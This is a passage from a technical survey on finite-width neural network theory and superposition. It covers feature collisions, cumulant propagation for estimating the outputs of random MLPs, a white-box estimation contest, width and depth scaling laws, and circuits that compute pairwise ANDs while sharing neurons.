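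Two features collide when their largest initial weights belong to the same neuron, which happens with probability 1/m. There are F(F−1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is about F²/(2m). In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so the overlap is positive and causes an error on the training inputs, and at least one of the features soon loses the neuron. In the other half, the signs differ, so the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes the interference. These collisions survive, which gives an expected F²/(4m) neurons with two features each.

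The experiments used 256 features and widths from 256 to 4,096. The predicted number of shared neurons falls from 64 at the smallest width to 4 at the largest. The measured numbers followed the predicted F²/m trend, and the constant of 1/4 was also fairly accurate.

The agreement at a width of 256 is surprising, because collisions among three or more features are common at that width and a count of pairs ignores them. One possible explanation is that each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, and that a displaced feature moves to another place at random. If F features are placed this way in a layer of m neurons, with at most one feature in each of the 2m places, about F²/(4m) neurons have both places filled, even when the layer is crowded. Nobody has checked whether displaced features behave this way.

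Avoiding collisions takes far more width than storing the features does. For 256 features, the expected number of shared neurons falls to one only at a width of about 16,000. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar scale in a proof about sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split another network's activations into separate features. The proof uses at least F² neurons so that, with high probability, each of F features has its own strongly aligned neuron at initialisation.

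The number of collisions is a finite-width effect of order 1/m, but the kernel calculation does not predict it. It gives every pair of outputs a small random coupling. Training here instead amplifies a few coincidences until the two directions in each pair are exactly opposite, and it removes the overlap between nearly all other pairs. This could not happen in lazy training, because the hidden weights would barely move.

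Averaging over pairs hides how cross-talk is distributed among features. At a width of 4,096, random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and each pair typically overlaps by about 0.016. After training, about 4 of the 32,640 pairs have an overlap of −1 and the rest have none, which gives a mean squared overlap of 1/(2m). Both averages fall with width in the same way, but the small amount of cross-talk that every feature has with random directions is replaced after training by a large amount in a few features.

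How much harm a collision does depends on the data. Opposite directions cause errors only when two features are active at once, which never happens in the training inputs. In the discussion below the preliminary report, one reader predicted that training on inputs with several active features would greatly reduce the number of shared neurons, perhaps to none. The researchers agreed that the assumption of at most one active feature per input matters and called for a test, but said that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

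## When do expansions in 1/width stop being reliable?

A first-order formula in 1/m is reliable only while the terms it leaves out are small. They are not small in the toy autoencoder with colliding features, because training moves the weights far from their initial values. They also grow with the number of training examples and layers, so the formula can fail even in a network that training barely changes.

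### More training examples than neurons

The Bayesian correction to a hidden layer's similarities contains a sum over pairs of training examples, so its size depends on P as well as m. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, work out the effect on the predictions of a network with one hidden layer and one output. To leading order, finite width shifts the average prediction by roughly

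P²Δ³/m

where Δ is the typical error that the infinite-width prediction still makes after P examples. More data raises P² but lowers Δ. If Δ² falls as 1/P^η, the shift scales as P^(2−3η/2)/m, which shrinks with more data only if η exceeds 4/3. The measurements that Ringel and colleagues cite give an η of about 1 in some settings and between 0.26 and 0.58 in others. Widening the network along with the data helps only partly. If the number of weights grows in proportion to P, then m grows as √P, and the shift stays constant at η = 1 but still grows for smaller η. They conclude that the series converges poorly unless P is much smaller than m. Few practical networks meet this condition, since fully connected layers typically have about a thousand neurons.

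A linear hidden layer shows how changes that are individually small add up. (Uncited calculations below are again short and unpublished.) Take P perpendicular training inputs of length 1, each with a target of 2 or −2. Observing the targets changes each entry of the similarity matrix K̂ by at most 4/m. But the changes all follow the pattern of the targets, so the response along that pattern, yᵀK̂y/|y|², rises from 1 to about 1 + 4P/m. For this network we can also find the response when m is large and P/m is fixed. It is s + P/m, where s is the positive solution of

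m s² − (m − P)s − |y|² = 0

| P/m | First-order response | Large-m response at fixed P/m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The first-order formula overstates the change by about a fifth when there is one example for every ten neurons, and gives twice the true change when there are as many examples as neurons.

The number of outputs also matters. With T outputs, the same linear layer's similarity matrix changes by (Σ_t y_t y_tᵀ − T·I)/m, so every output adds a term. If each target is 1 or −1 at random, the largest relative change is (P − 1)/m with one output and about (P + 2√(PT))/m with many. For P = 100 examples and a width of m = 1,000, that is 0.10 with one output and 0.24 with fifty.

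For features, the clearest case is a linear autoencoder that has to return F inputs, each with one feature active at strength 1. Then P and T both equal F, and the first-order formula gives an expected squared hidden response of

1 − (F − 1)/m

This reaches zero at F = m + 1 and is negative for any larger F, which is impossible for a squared length. The formula fails just as superposition begins. A linear network with m hidden neurons cannot reproduce more than m independent inputs exactly, so beyond that point no choice of weights fits the data that the calculation conditions on.

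A formula by Ringel and colleagues for linear networks with one output leads to the same ratio. For independent Gaussian input coordinates and plenty of data, the relative correction to the remaining error is of order n₀/m, where n₀ is the number of input coordinates. If every feature has its own coordinate, this ratio equals F/m. The expansion is accurate when F/m is small, but superposition requires F/m above 1.

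First-order theory can still be useful outside its range. It gives rules for adjusting weight scales and noise when moving from a narrow network to a wide one, and practitioners find that rules of this kind work even when P is much larger than m. Ringel and colleagues say nobody has explained why.

### Too many layers

Depth has a similar effect. For a single input to a ReLU network with width m and L layers, the relative variance of the last hidden layer's kernel over random weights is (1 + 5/m)^L − 1. With a width of 256 and 32 layers, this is 0.86, whereas the first-order formula, 5L/m, gives 0.63. The distribution is also skewed, so the average kernel is a poor estimate of a typical network's kernel. If we treat the distribution as log-normal, half of these networks have a kernel below about 0.73 times the average.

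These figures describe an ensemble of networks, whereas interference arises in one particular network as its inputs vary. An experiment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their weights, is closer to that situation. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) fix the weights of one random multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary fully connected network, and estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs.

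### Propagating cumulants

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Wu and colleagues instead track the cumulants of the activations' distribution from layer to layer, up to some maximum order R: the means, the covariances, and third- and higher-order cumulants. The method, cumulant propagation, has four steps.

1. Start from the input distribution, which has mean zero, the identity as its covariance matrix and no higher cumulants.
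2. At each weight matrix, multiply the cumulants of order r by r copies of the matrix. This step is exact.
3. At each nonlinearity, expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution, and use the coefficients to compute the new cumulants from the old ones. This step leaves out small terms.
4. At the output, read off the mean.

If the inputs Z_i to the neurons are jointly Gaussian, the third step gives a covariance of

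Cov[φ(Z_i), φ(Z_j)] = Σ_r (1/r!) φ̂_{i,r} φ̂_{j,r} Cov[Z_i, Z_j]^r

where φ̂_{i,r} is a Hermite coefficient of the activation function at neuron i. For two different neurons, the covariance of their inputs is typically about 1/√m, so later terms in the sum shrink quickly. For a neuron paired with itself the covariance is of order 1, and the later terms do not shrink with width at all. Wu and colleagues therefore expand powers of the activation function separately to handle repeated neurons. When R is odd, they also track one extra number, a trace of the cumulants of order R + 1. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

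With these corrections, the mean squared error at width m and fixed depth falls as 1/m^R. Propagating means and covariances takes about m³ operations per layer, as many as running m inputs, but it gives an error of order 1/m², which sampling would need about m² random inputs to match. For higher orders, Wu and colleagues store the cumulants in a factorised form that saves another factor of m. They proved that, at fixed depth and for any target error of order 1/m² or smaller, the method needs a factor of m fewer operations than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while most of the experiments use ReLU.

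At a width of 256, the factorised method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100, though one version exceeded 100 at some budgets. With eight, the method fell behind sampling at R = 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/m)^R. The ratio L/m also controls the ensemble calculations, although the average here is over inputs instead of weights.

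The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3, so the average output became a small probability. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the third-order method had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities around two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. False alarms in a thresholded readout are rare events too, and in the bottleneck calculations their rate depended strongly on the fourth cumulant. A method that propagates higher cumulants could therefore be useful for studying cross-talk, if it worked on networks with learned features.

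### A public test at greater depth

ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as depth grows, and it invited others to improve on them in a contest run with AIcrowd. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average activation of each final-layer neuron within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling.

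The challenge's warm-up used networks with a width of 256 and eight layers, and the first scored round raised the depth to 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). The organisers then changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive.

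| Hidden layers, L | Width, m | L/m | Relative kernel variance, first order | Relative kernel variance, exact | Reported comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1/64 | 0.078 | 0.080 | Cumulants ahead by a factor of 10 to 100 |
| 8 | 256 | 1/32 | 0.156 | 0.167 | Cumulants fall behind at order 4 |
| 32 | 256 | 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.857 | Variations of sampling did best |
| 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 | 0.078 | 0.081 | Second round, designed to help cumulants |

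The second-round networks have the same L/m as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had done well. If the conjectured error is right, going from 4 to 32 layers at a width of 256 multiplies the third-order error by 8³, or 512. Sampling error, relative to the variance of the output, does not depend on depth. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's digest of other entries prepared with the help of a language model, provides some support for the conjecture. It reports one team's measurements, in which the error grows as L^2.69 at third order and L^4.13 at fourth order, close to the conjectured L³ and L⁴.

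Entrants also improved sampling, the baseline for cumulant methods. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly over directions and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), an entry that used no sampling, started with a formula that corrects each neuron's Gaussian mean using its third and fourth cumulants. When Pepper supplied the true values of these two cumulants, the mean squared error in the final layer fell from about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. A short series was therefore accurate enough even at L/m = 1/8, provided that its inputs were right. Those inputs were hard to compute. By Pepper's count, carrying the full set of third-order cumulants through 32 layers would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire compute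 budget. The submitted method used an approximation that needed less computation, and its error was about four times that of evenly spread sampling with the same number of operations.

### What training adds

All these networks are random, but training can make a cumulant large at any order while leaving the lower ones at zero. For example, if two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and a trained circuit computes their product, any two of the three numbers are independent. Every covariance is therefore zero, but the third-order cumulant of all three is 1. A circuit that multiplies r such features produces a cumulant of order r + 1 with the same property, so in a calculation that stops at order r, the output would appear unrelated to its inputs. The size of this cumulant does not depend on m, so widening the network does not make it negligible.

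Superposition also produces large high-order cumulants. In the earlier bottleneck with 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, and 1,000 dimensions, the activation vector has an excess kurtosis of about 0.11 along a random direction. Along a feature's direction it is about 3.7, because that feature contributes at full strength, and the sixth cumulant is about 145 in units where the variance is 1. The expansion of the density around a Gaussian divides these last two numbers by 24 and 720, which gives 0.15 and 0.20. The later term is larger, so there is no good place to cut the series off. If m and F grow together while p stays fixed, the excess kurtosis along a feature direction stays near 3.7.

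*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a similar reason why ARC's method does not carry over to trained networks: the method tracks the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian, but in a trained network particular higher-order departures can matter much more. Wu and colleagues may have run into this problem in a small experiment, where they used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the estimates became less accurate once the weights were no longer random.

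ARC's proposed remedy is to supply the estimator with "advice" about which departures to track. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as the network acquires it and convert that structure into advice. For a bottleneck with independent features, the ideal advice is easy to write down. The cumulants of order r are exactly

Σ_i κ_r(x_i) W_i ⊗ … ⊗ W_i (r copies of W_i)

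where κ_r(x_i) is the cumulant of feature i alone. In the example, the 10,000 feature directions take ten million numbers to store and fix the cumulants of every order, whereas a table of all fourth-order cumulants would need about 40 billion. But someone has to find the directions first, and the next nonlinearity will mix the features in ways this formula does not cover.

It is an open question whether suitable advice always exists. ARC conjectures in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that every network has a short explanation that lets an estimator match the accuracy of sampling without running the network on random inputs. A stronger conjecture, that such estimators can always do strictly better than sampling, is false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues report a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026), found by an internal OpenAI model, but it does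 not refute the original conjecture.

### Theories that include feature learning from the start

Another approach lets the hidden layer adapt at leading order, instead of adding terms to a theory in which it never adapts. The simplest such method multiplies the infinite-width kernel by a single number and solves an equation for that number, such as the quadratic for s in the linear example. The value of s depends on the training errors, which in turn depend on s, so physicists call the method self-consistent. Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky developed it for deep linear networks, and Pacelli and colleagues extended it to nonlinear ones.

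Kernel scaling, as Ringel and colleagues call it, requires only the eigenvalues of a P × P kernel, which take about P³ operations to compute, and the solution of one equation. For a linear network with 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, its predictions closely matched the outputs of trained networks. But it treats a sum over the data as Gaussian, and this approximation fails once the network has learned the linear part of its target and only the nonlinear parts remain. Suitably scaled networks can learn quadratic and cubic parts from a number of examples proportional to n₀, while a rescaled kernel needs around n₀² or n₀³. Rescaling also leaves the ratios between the kernel's entries unchanged, so it cannot describe a layer that learns to give some features more space than others.

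Dynamical mean-field theory allows the whole kernel to change. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan developed it in 2022 for networks in the mean-field limit, where neurons move by a finite amount even at infinite width. Each neuron follows a random path through training that depends on the other neurons only through averages. These averages are kernels that compare activations, or gradients, for every pair of training inputs and every pair of times. To solve the theory for a nonlinear network, one guesses the kernels, simulates many independent neurons, recomputes the kernels from them, and repeats until the kernels stop changing.

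In 2023, Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated the fluctuations around this solution at finite width. Their result is still an expansion in 1/m, but it starts from a network that has learned features, and that learning can be of any strength. They found that feature learning can reduce the variance of the final kernel and of the predictions in networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks with strong feature learning, the variance can build up from layer to layer.

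Solving the theory often takes far more compute than training the network directly. With 100 training inputs and 100 time steps, each kernel has 10⁸ entries. The fluctuations involve covariances between pairs of entries, or up to 10¹⁶ numbers, unless the data has enough symmetry to reduce them.

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (2025), by Niclas Göring and colleagues, describes the distribution of weights that noisy gradient descent eventually reaches in a network with one hidden layer, without following training through time. It treats each neuron as responding to the average effect of the others. At finite width, the model predicts a sudden transition at which neurons align with the target. The basic version predicted roughly when this happens but underestimated how much the network's predictions then improve. The theory matched trained networks only after the researchers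 added a mechanism by which neurons increasingly favour the relevant inputs.

None of these three methods appears to have been applied to features in superposition in published work. One obstacle is that dynamical mean-field theory usually assumes that the number of outputs stays fixed as the network widens, whereas a toy autoencoder in superposition has more outputs than hidden dimensions at every width. The theories of Cowsik and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues apply when F exceeds m, but they assume a statistical form for the trained weights and then minimise the loss, without deriving that form from the training dynamics.

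## Is the 1/width law of superposition the same as that of finite-width theory?

Theories of superposition and of finite width both predict that a network's loss falls as 1/m, where m is the width. In the toy autoencoders of Liu and colleagues, the exponent comes from squared overlaps between feature directions. In finite-width theory, it comes from random differences between a network and its infinite-width limit. The two laws hold under different conditions, and some experiments could distinguish them.

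### Where each 1/m comes from

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, named the finite-width version variance-limited scaling. Fix the training set, start the network's output at zero and widen the network. For a given input with target y, the trained prediction f is the infinite-width prediction f_∞ plus a random term of order 1/√m. Averaging the squared error over initialisations gives

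E[(f − y)²] = (f_∞ − y)² + C/m + smaller terms

The constant C combines the variance of the random term with a shift of order 1/m in the average prediction. Only the 1/m part of the loss shrinks as the network widens. The rest remains because a fixed training set limits even an infinitely wide network. In deep networks, Bahri and colleagues found that the 1/m part falls with width with an exponent of about 1, regardless of architecture or dataset.

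They contrast this with resolution-limited scaling, in which either the size of the model or the amount of data is the bottleneck and the other is effectively unlimited. The exponent then depends on the data. The toy autoencoders of Liu and colleagues are resolution-limited, since they train on fresh examples at every step and have too few dimensions. Bahri and colleagues also give a solvable example, in which a linear model sees m combinations of F underlying features and learns a linear target from unlimited data. If the features are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², a short calculation reduces the formula for the model's loss to a constant times σ²(F − m). This is also the error of the best untied linear readout from a layer of width m. The scaling-law literature therefore already contains overlap error, but as a case of resolution-limited scaling rather than as a variance-limited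 correction.

Liu and colleagues make the same distinction in their conference slides. They describe variance-limited scaling as many neurons working on one task and averaging out one another's noise, and superposition as "too few neurons for too many features". They add that the averaging explanation applies to networks with more parameters than the task requires, and may matter less for language models.

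The two kinds of scaling can occur in the same system. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that in linear models the bottleneck always has a resolution-limited exponent, while the other quantities have variance-limited exponents. A language model has several widths, and designers usually widen the residual stream and hidden layers together. A single fitted exponent could therefore combine the effects of feature overlap in one and averaging in the other.

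A third 1/m law has no established cause. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute x², with a penalty that switched off unneeded neurons. They varied the number of active neurons by changing the strength of the penalty relative to the task, and the loss was roughly inversely proportional to that number. When the network had to compute two squares, each active neuron helped compute only one of them, so there was no superposition. Liu and colleagues cite this model as a case of averaging over independent noise. But when Song and colleagues looked for averaging, they found that the small circuits that each computed x² made almost perfectly correlated or anticorrelated errors. Averaging gives a 1/m law only when errors are uncorrelated.

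### When fluctuation error begins to matter

At fixed width, fluctuation error can be negligible for a small training set and dominate for a large one. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured the training-set size at which this change happens. They trained single-output ReLU networks on polynomials of the input's projection onto a single direction, using 20 training sets and 20 initialisations for each setting. To isolate the fluctuations, they averaged the outputs of the 20 networks that shared a training set. They defined the onset as the number of examples P at which this averaging removes half the test error.

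The number of examples P at which fluctuations began to dominate grew roughly as the square root of the width m, so quadrupling the width only about doubled it. On this task, the infinite-width error falls as 1/P² and the variance of the trained network's tangent kernel falls as 1/m, so the two are equal when P is of order √m. The square root is therefore specific to tasks with this learning curve.

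Feature learning delayed the onset of variance-limited behaviour but did not prevent it. Lazy networks always did worse than the infinite-width limit, while feature-learning networks could beat the infinite-width kernel over an intermediate range of P before they too became variance-limited. Atanasov and colleagues found qualitatively similar behaviour in wide image classifiers. The polynomial tasks have only one relevant direction, so they don't force features to overlap and can't be used to compare fluctuation error with overlap error in one network.

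### Experiments that separate the two

Averaging over seeds is the usual test for fluctuation error, but it also reduces overlap error. The average output of R autoencoders of width m with linear tied readouts is exactly the output of one autoencoder of width Rm. Each feature's direction in the wider autoencoder is the concatenation of its R original directions, divided by √R. If the seeds arrange the directions independently, the variance of the cross-talk falls by a factor of R, just as fluctuation error does.

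A ReLU decoder changes this only partly. Its bias shrinks active features in every network, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share. In the running example of 10,000 features, 50 of them active, and 1,000 dimensions, this shared error makes up about 40 per cent of the loss under the Gaussian theory of Guo and colleagues. Averaging 20 networks would leave about 44 per cent of the loss, according to a short, unpublished calculation that assumes cross-talk is independent between seeds. This autoencoder would count as variance-limited by the criterion of Atanasov and colleagues, although all its loss comes from having too few dimensions.

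Raising the width m past the number of features F is a much better test. The table compares the two laws for 1,000 features, with both errors set to 1 at a width of 100. The overlap column uses the minimum mean squared overlap, which is proportional to (F−m)/m.

| Width, m | Overlap error | Fluctuation error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 900 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
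| 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.05 |

When m is below about a tenth of F, the two curves have almost the same slope, so experiments on very narrow layers cannot distinguish them. They separate clearly near m = F. The test requires trained feature directions, because random ones still overlap when m exceeds F. It also requires a fixed training set, because with unlimited noiseless data an autoencoder can reach zero loss once m equals F, and then it has no fluctuation error either.

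Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Liu and colleagues used at most 150 dimensions for 1,000 features and 1,024 dimensions for 10,240 features. Shi and colleagues describe a related test by Stevinson and colleagues, who gave a small classifier as many dimensions as classes. The learned directions became perpendicular, and all 1,000 attempts to fool the classifier with small changes to the input failed. This supports the geometric half of the prediction, but the test measured whether attacks succeeded, not the loss. Lecomte and colleagues showed, by counting chance collisions, that interference from random initialisation can continue past m = F, but they did not test how the loss scales.

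We can also run the same test at fixed width by raising F past m, which doesn't require a very wide network. Overlap error should appear only once F exceeds m. There is no reason to expect fluctuation error on the original features to change at that point.

Varying k, the number of active features, is a less decisive test. Liu and colleagues varied its average from 1 to about 7.5 and found that the loss was roughly proportional to k, while the width exponent did not change. Overlap error should grow with k, but fluctuation error can too, because inputs with more active features have larger norms. A loss that grows as k², as Guo and colleagues found in wider autoencoders, would be harder to explain by averaging over neurons.

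### Width in language models

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation on four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and used its row in the output head as the feature's direction. The output head is the final matrix, which scores possible next tokens. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

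They then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

loss = c/m^γ + constant

with the same c and γ for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and collection. The constants absorb the unpredictability of the text and other differences unrelated to width. The fit gave γ = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they combined a published exponent of 0.35 for the number of parameters with their own finding that this number grows as m^2.52, which gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

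Both values are below 1 by about twice their quoted uncertainties. The geometry of equally long directions does not explain the difference, since the factor (F−m)/m falls slightly faster than 1/m. A larger problem is that wider models usually also have more layers, so the estimated effect of width includes any improvement from depth.

Later fits separate the two. In their slides, Liu and colleagues report exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted 235 Chinchilla training runs and obtained 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. They argue that the true exponents are both 1 and that research should turn to the coefficients. With L layers and enough training, their formula is

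loss = c_w/m + c_d/L + constant

For Chinchilla, c_w is 381 ± 8, c_d is 2.98 ± 0.21 and the constant is 1.785. In a model of width 2,048 with 32 layers, limited width would therefore add about 0.19 to the loss and limited depth about 0.09. For Pythia, the coefficients are 539 ± 52 and 7.26 ± 1.11, but these come from only six models, evaluated on different text. The two terms cannot be separated for a third family, Farseer, because its depth is exactly proportional to its width.

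### Does the exponent identify the cause?

Shi and colleagues object that the fit supports an interpretation of the output head but does not identify what limits the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues did not measure overlaps in intermediate layers. Shi and colleagues call for testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

No direct reply seems to have appeared. In the original paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that computation in the transformer's layers also contributes to the loss. They argue that if designers balance depth against width, this contribution should be about as large as the one from width, and an overall exponent near 1 would still be consistent with superposition. But if both contributions scale the same way, one cannot tell from the exponent how much of the loss comes from overlap.

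Liu and Gore attribute the depth term to averaging, in which many layers do similar work and their errors partly cancel. Their formula therefore has two terms with the same exponent but different proposed causes. The exponent helps to choose between explanations for depth, because layers that approximated a smooth process in small steps would give 1/L³. It doesn't distinguish overlap from averaging for width, because both predict 1/m.

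Language models typically see most of their training text only once, which is closer to unlimited data than to the fixed training set of variance-limited scaling. This offers some support for overlap among features as the source of the 1/width law. It does not rule out averaging over neurons, since Liu and Gore believe that averaging over layers occurs in the same models.

The size of the width term provides a stricter test than its exponent. To explain how overlap affects a language model's loss, Liu and colleagues consider a final hidden state that points along the correct token's row. Suppose the correct token has a score of S, and the F other tokens have rows of the same length that overlap with it at random, with mean squared overlap 1/m. Their scores then have mean zero and variance S²/m. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives a loss of approximately

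ln[1 + Fe^(−S)(1 + S²/(2m))]

Expanding this in 1/m gives a coefficient of

(S²/2) × Fe^(−S)/(1 + Fe^(−S))

With 50,000 tokens, the coefficient is at most about 36 for any S, while the fitted value for Chinchilla is 381. On this rough, unpublished estimate, random overlap in the output head accounts for at most a tenth of the width term. The estimate ignores contexts with several plausible next tokens, and actual overlaps could be larger than 1/m by a constant factor. Unless these simplifications explain the gap, most of the width term must come from elsewhere in the network. Features may overlap there too, but nobody has measured that overlap for these fits.

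### Overlap between gradients

A rival account, *Law of Neural Interaction* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measures interference using the gradients of the outputs with respect to the inputs instead of weight overlaps. It argues that weight overlaps describe the toy autoencoder well but do not extend easily to deep networks. Multiplying the gradient's components in pairs and averaging over the data gives a matrix whose entry (i, j) is large when the outputs respond to inputs i and j together. The paper calls non-zero off-diagonal entries gradient superposition. It measures this both by the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries and by that sum as a fraction of the sum of all squared entries.

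They held the number of parameters fixed and varied the network's shape. In image and sequence models, a larger off-diagonal share went with a lower test loss, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.90. They also trained small language models with 0.3 to 10 million parameters. Among the best models at each size, the loss correlated at −0.97 with the share and +0.88 with the sum. They conclude that a network generalises well when interactions make up much of its sensitivity but are small in absolute terms.

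For models with at least a million parameters, the best width was about 21 to 43 times the number of layers. Liu and Gore's coefficients imply a best width-to-layer ratio of 37 for Pythia and 64 for Chinchilla. They also find that any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent, so the best ratio is weak evidence for either account.

Sun and colleagues build on the work of Liu and colleagues and do not dispute the 1/m law. Their results concern how to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. Their measure, the off-diagonal share, can be large without any cross-talk. For example, a network that correctly outputs x₁ + x₂ has a share of one half because the task itself combines the two inputs. In a linear autoencoder whose unit directions form a tight frame, a short calculation gives a share of 1 − m/F. Widening this autoencoder lowers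 both the share and the loss, whereas Sun and colleagues found that the two moved in opposite directions when they varied the shape of their networks.

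## How much error do circuits cause one another when they share neurons?

Reading out a stored feature takes one inner product. Computing a new feature takes neurons, and each neuron applies its nonlinearity to the sum of all its inputs. Two circuits that share a neuron can therefore disturb each other even if their inputs are perfectly separate. Most of the theory on this subject consists of constructions, in which researchers choose the weights by hand and then estimate the error. (Uncited calculations below are again short and unpublished.)

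### The AND of every pair

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with F on-or-off features, at most k of which are on at once. The network must compute the logical AND of every pair of features, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1). With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

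Hänni and colleagues let circuits share neurons by connecting each neuron to each feature with a small probability q. Each connection has a weight of 1 and each neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of its features are on. The readout for features i and j is the average of all the neurons connected to both. If i and j are the only features on, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the readout is also 1.

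Errors arise when other active features connect to the same neurons:

- If i and j are both on, the other k − 2 active features raise the readout by about (k−2)q.
- If only one of them is on, the readout should be 0 but is about (k−1)q.
- If neither is on, a neuron fires only if it connects to two other active features, so the error is about k²q²/2.

These errors are averages, and they are always positive. The readout also fluctuates around its average by about √(k/(mq)), because it averages only about mq² neurons. With 10,000 neurons, q = 0.05 and three features on, the readout is about 1.05 ± 0.04 if both features are on and 0.10 ± 0.06 if only one is. A threshold of 1/2 easily separates the two cases, so 10,000 neurons can compute what would otherwise take 499,500.

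Hänni and colleagues set q to log²F/√m and prove that, for fixed k and large F, a width of order log⁸F/ε² keeps every readout within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. This worst-case bound rests on concentration inequalities, which limit how often a sum of random terms strays far from its mean, rather than on an expansion in 1/m. It is not very informative for layers of ordinary size. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the formula gives q = 0.48 (with natural logarithms), and with three features on, a readout that should be 0 would be about 0.95. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸F, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. That is only 20 times smaller than the number of pairs of features.

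### Random layers

Hänni and colleagues also proved that an untrained layer with Gaussian weights and no biases contains all the ANDs. For features i and j, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign and subtracts the rest. When both features are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the added activations are larger on average than the subtracted ones. Otherwise, the two sums cancel on average.

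The readout is a sum of m independent terms, so its squared error on a given input is exactly proportional to 1/m. For large k, its typical error is

(π^{3/2}/2) × k/√m ≈ 2.8k/√m

With ten active features, the estimated error is 0.28 at a width of 10,000 and 0.028 at a width of a million. The estimate comes from a central-limit argument. The error is a finite-width correction in the sense of the earlier sections, because it comes from having only m neurons, and an infinitely wide random layer would compute every AND exactly.

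The result holds only if the number of active features, k, stays the same. The difference between the two groups of neurons shrinks as 1/√k, so a readout scaled for ten active features is wrong for five, and extra width does not help. Hänni and colleagues therefore add a small network that brings all inputs to nearly the same length.

Trained networks can find a similar solution. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks with 100 inputs, usually three on at a time, and typically 1,000 hidden neurons. Each neuron's weights took only two values, for example 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Unlike in the sparse construction, every neuron contributed to every output. The readout for a pair of inputs again added the neurons that gave both inputs the same weight and subtracted those that gave them different weights. When Newgas froze the first layer at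 random values, training found a similar readout, and the two-valued weights improved the loss over random ones only by a constant factor.

Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout is of order k²/m in the dense circuit, as in the random layer, and k/(√m log²F) in the sparse one. By this estimate, the dense circuit has lower variance when k is below √m/log²F. If we ignore constants, that limit is about 1.5 for the trained networks, which had three active inputs, so the comparison does not explain why training produced the dense circuit. Newgas suggests that the reason may instead be weight decay, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons.

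### Layers that remove errors

In a deeper network, the inputs to each layer also contain cross-talk. Each neuron in the sparse construction takes input from about qF features, and each feature adds a random error of about √(k/m), whether or not it is on. In each neuron, these errors add up to about √(qFk/m). Since q is roughly 1/√m, this total is small only if m is well above F^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives this width, but one of its theorems gives √F, which this estimate does not support for the sparse construction.

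If the output of one such layer feeds the next, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing a correction layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

1. Read every feature from the noisy activations.
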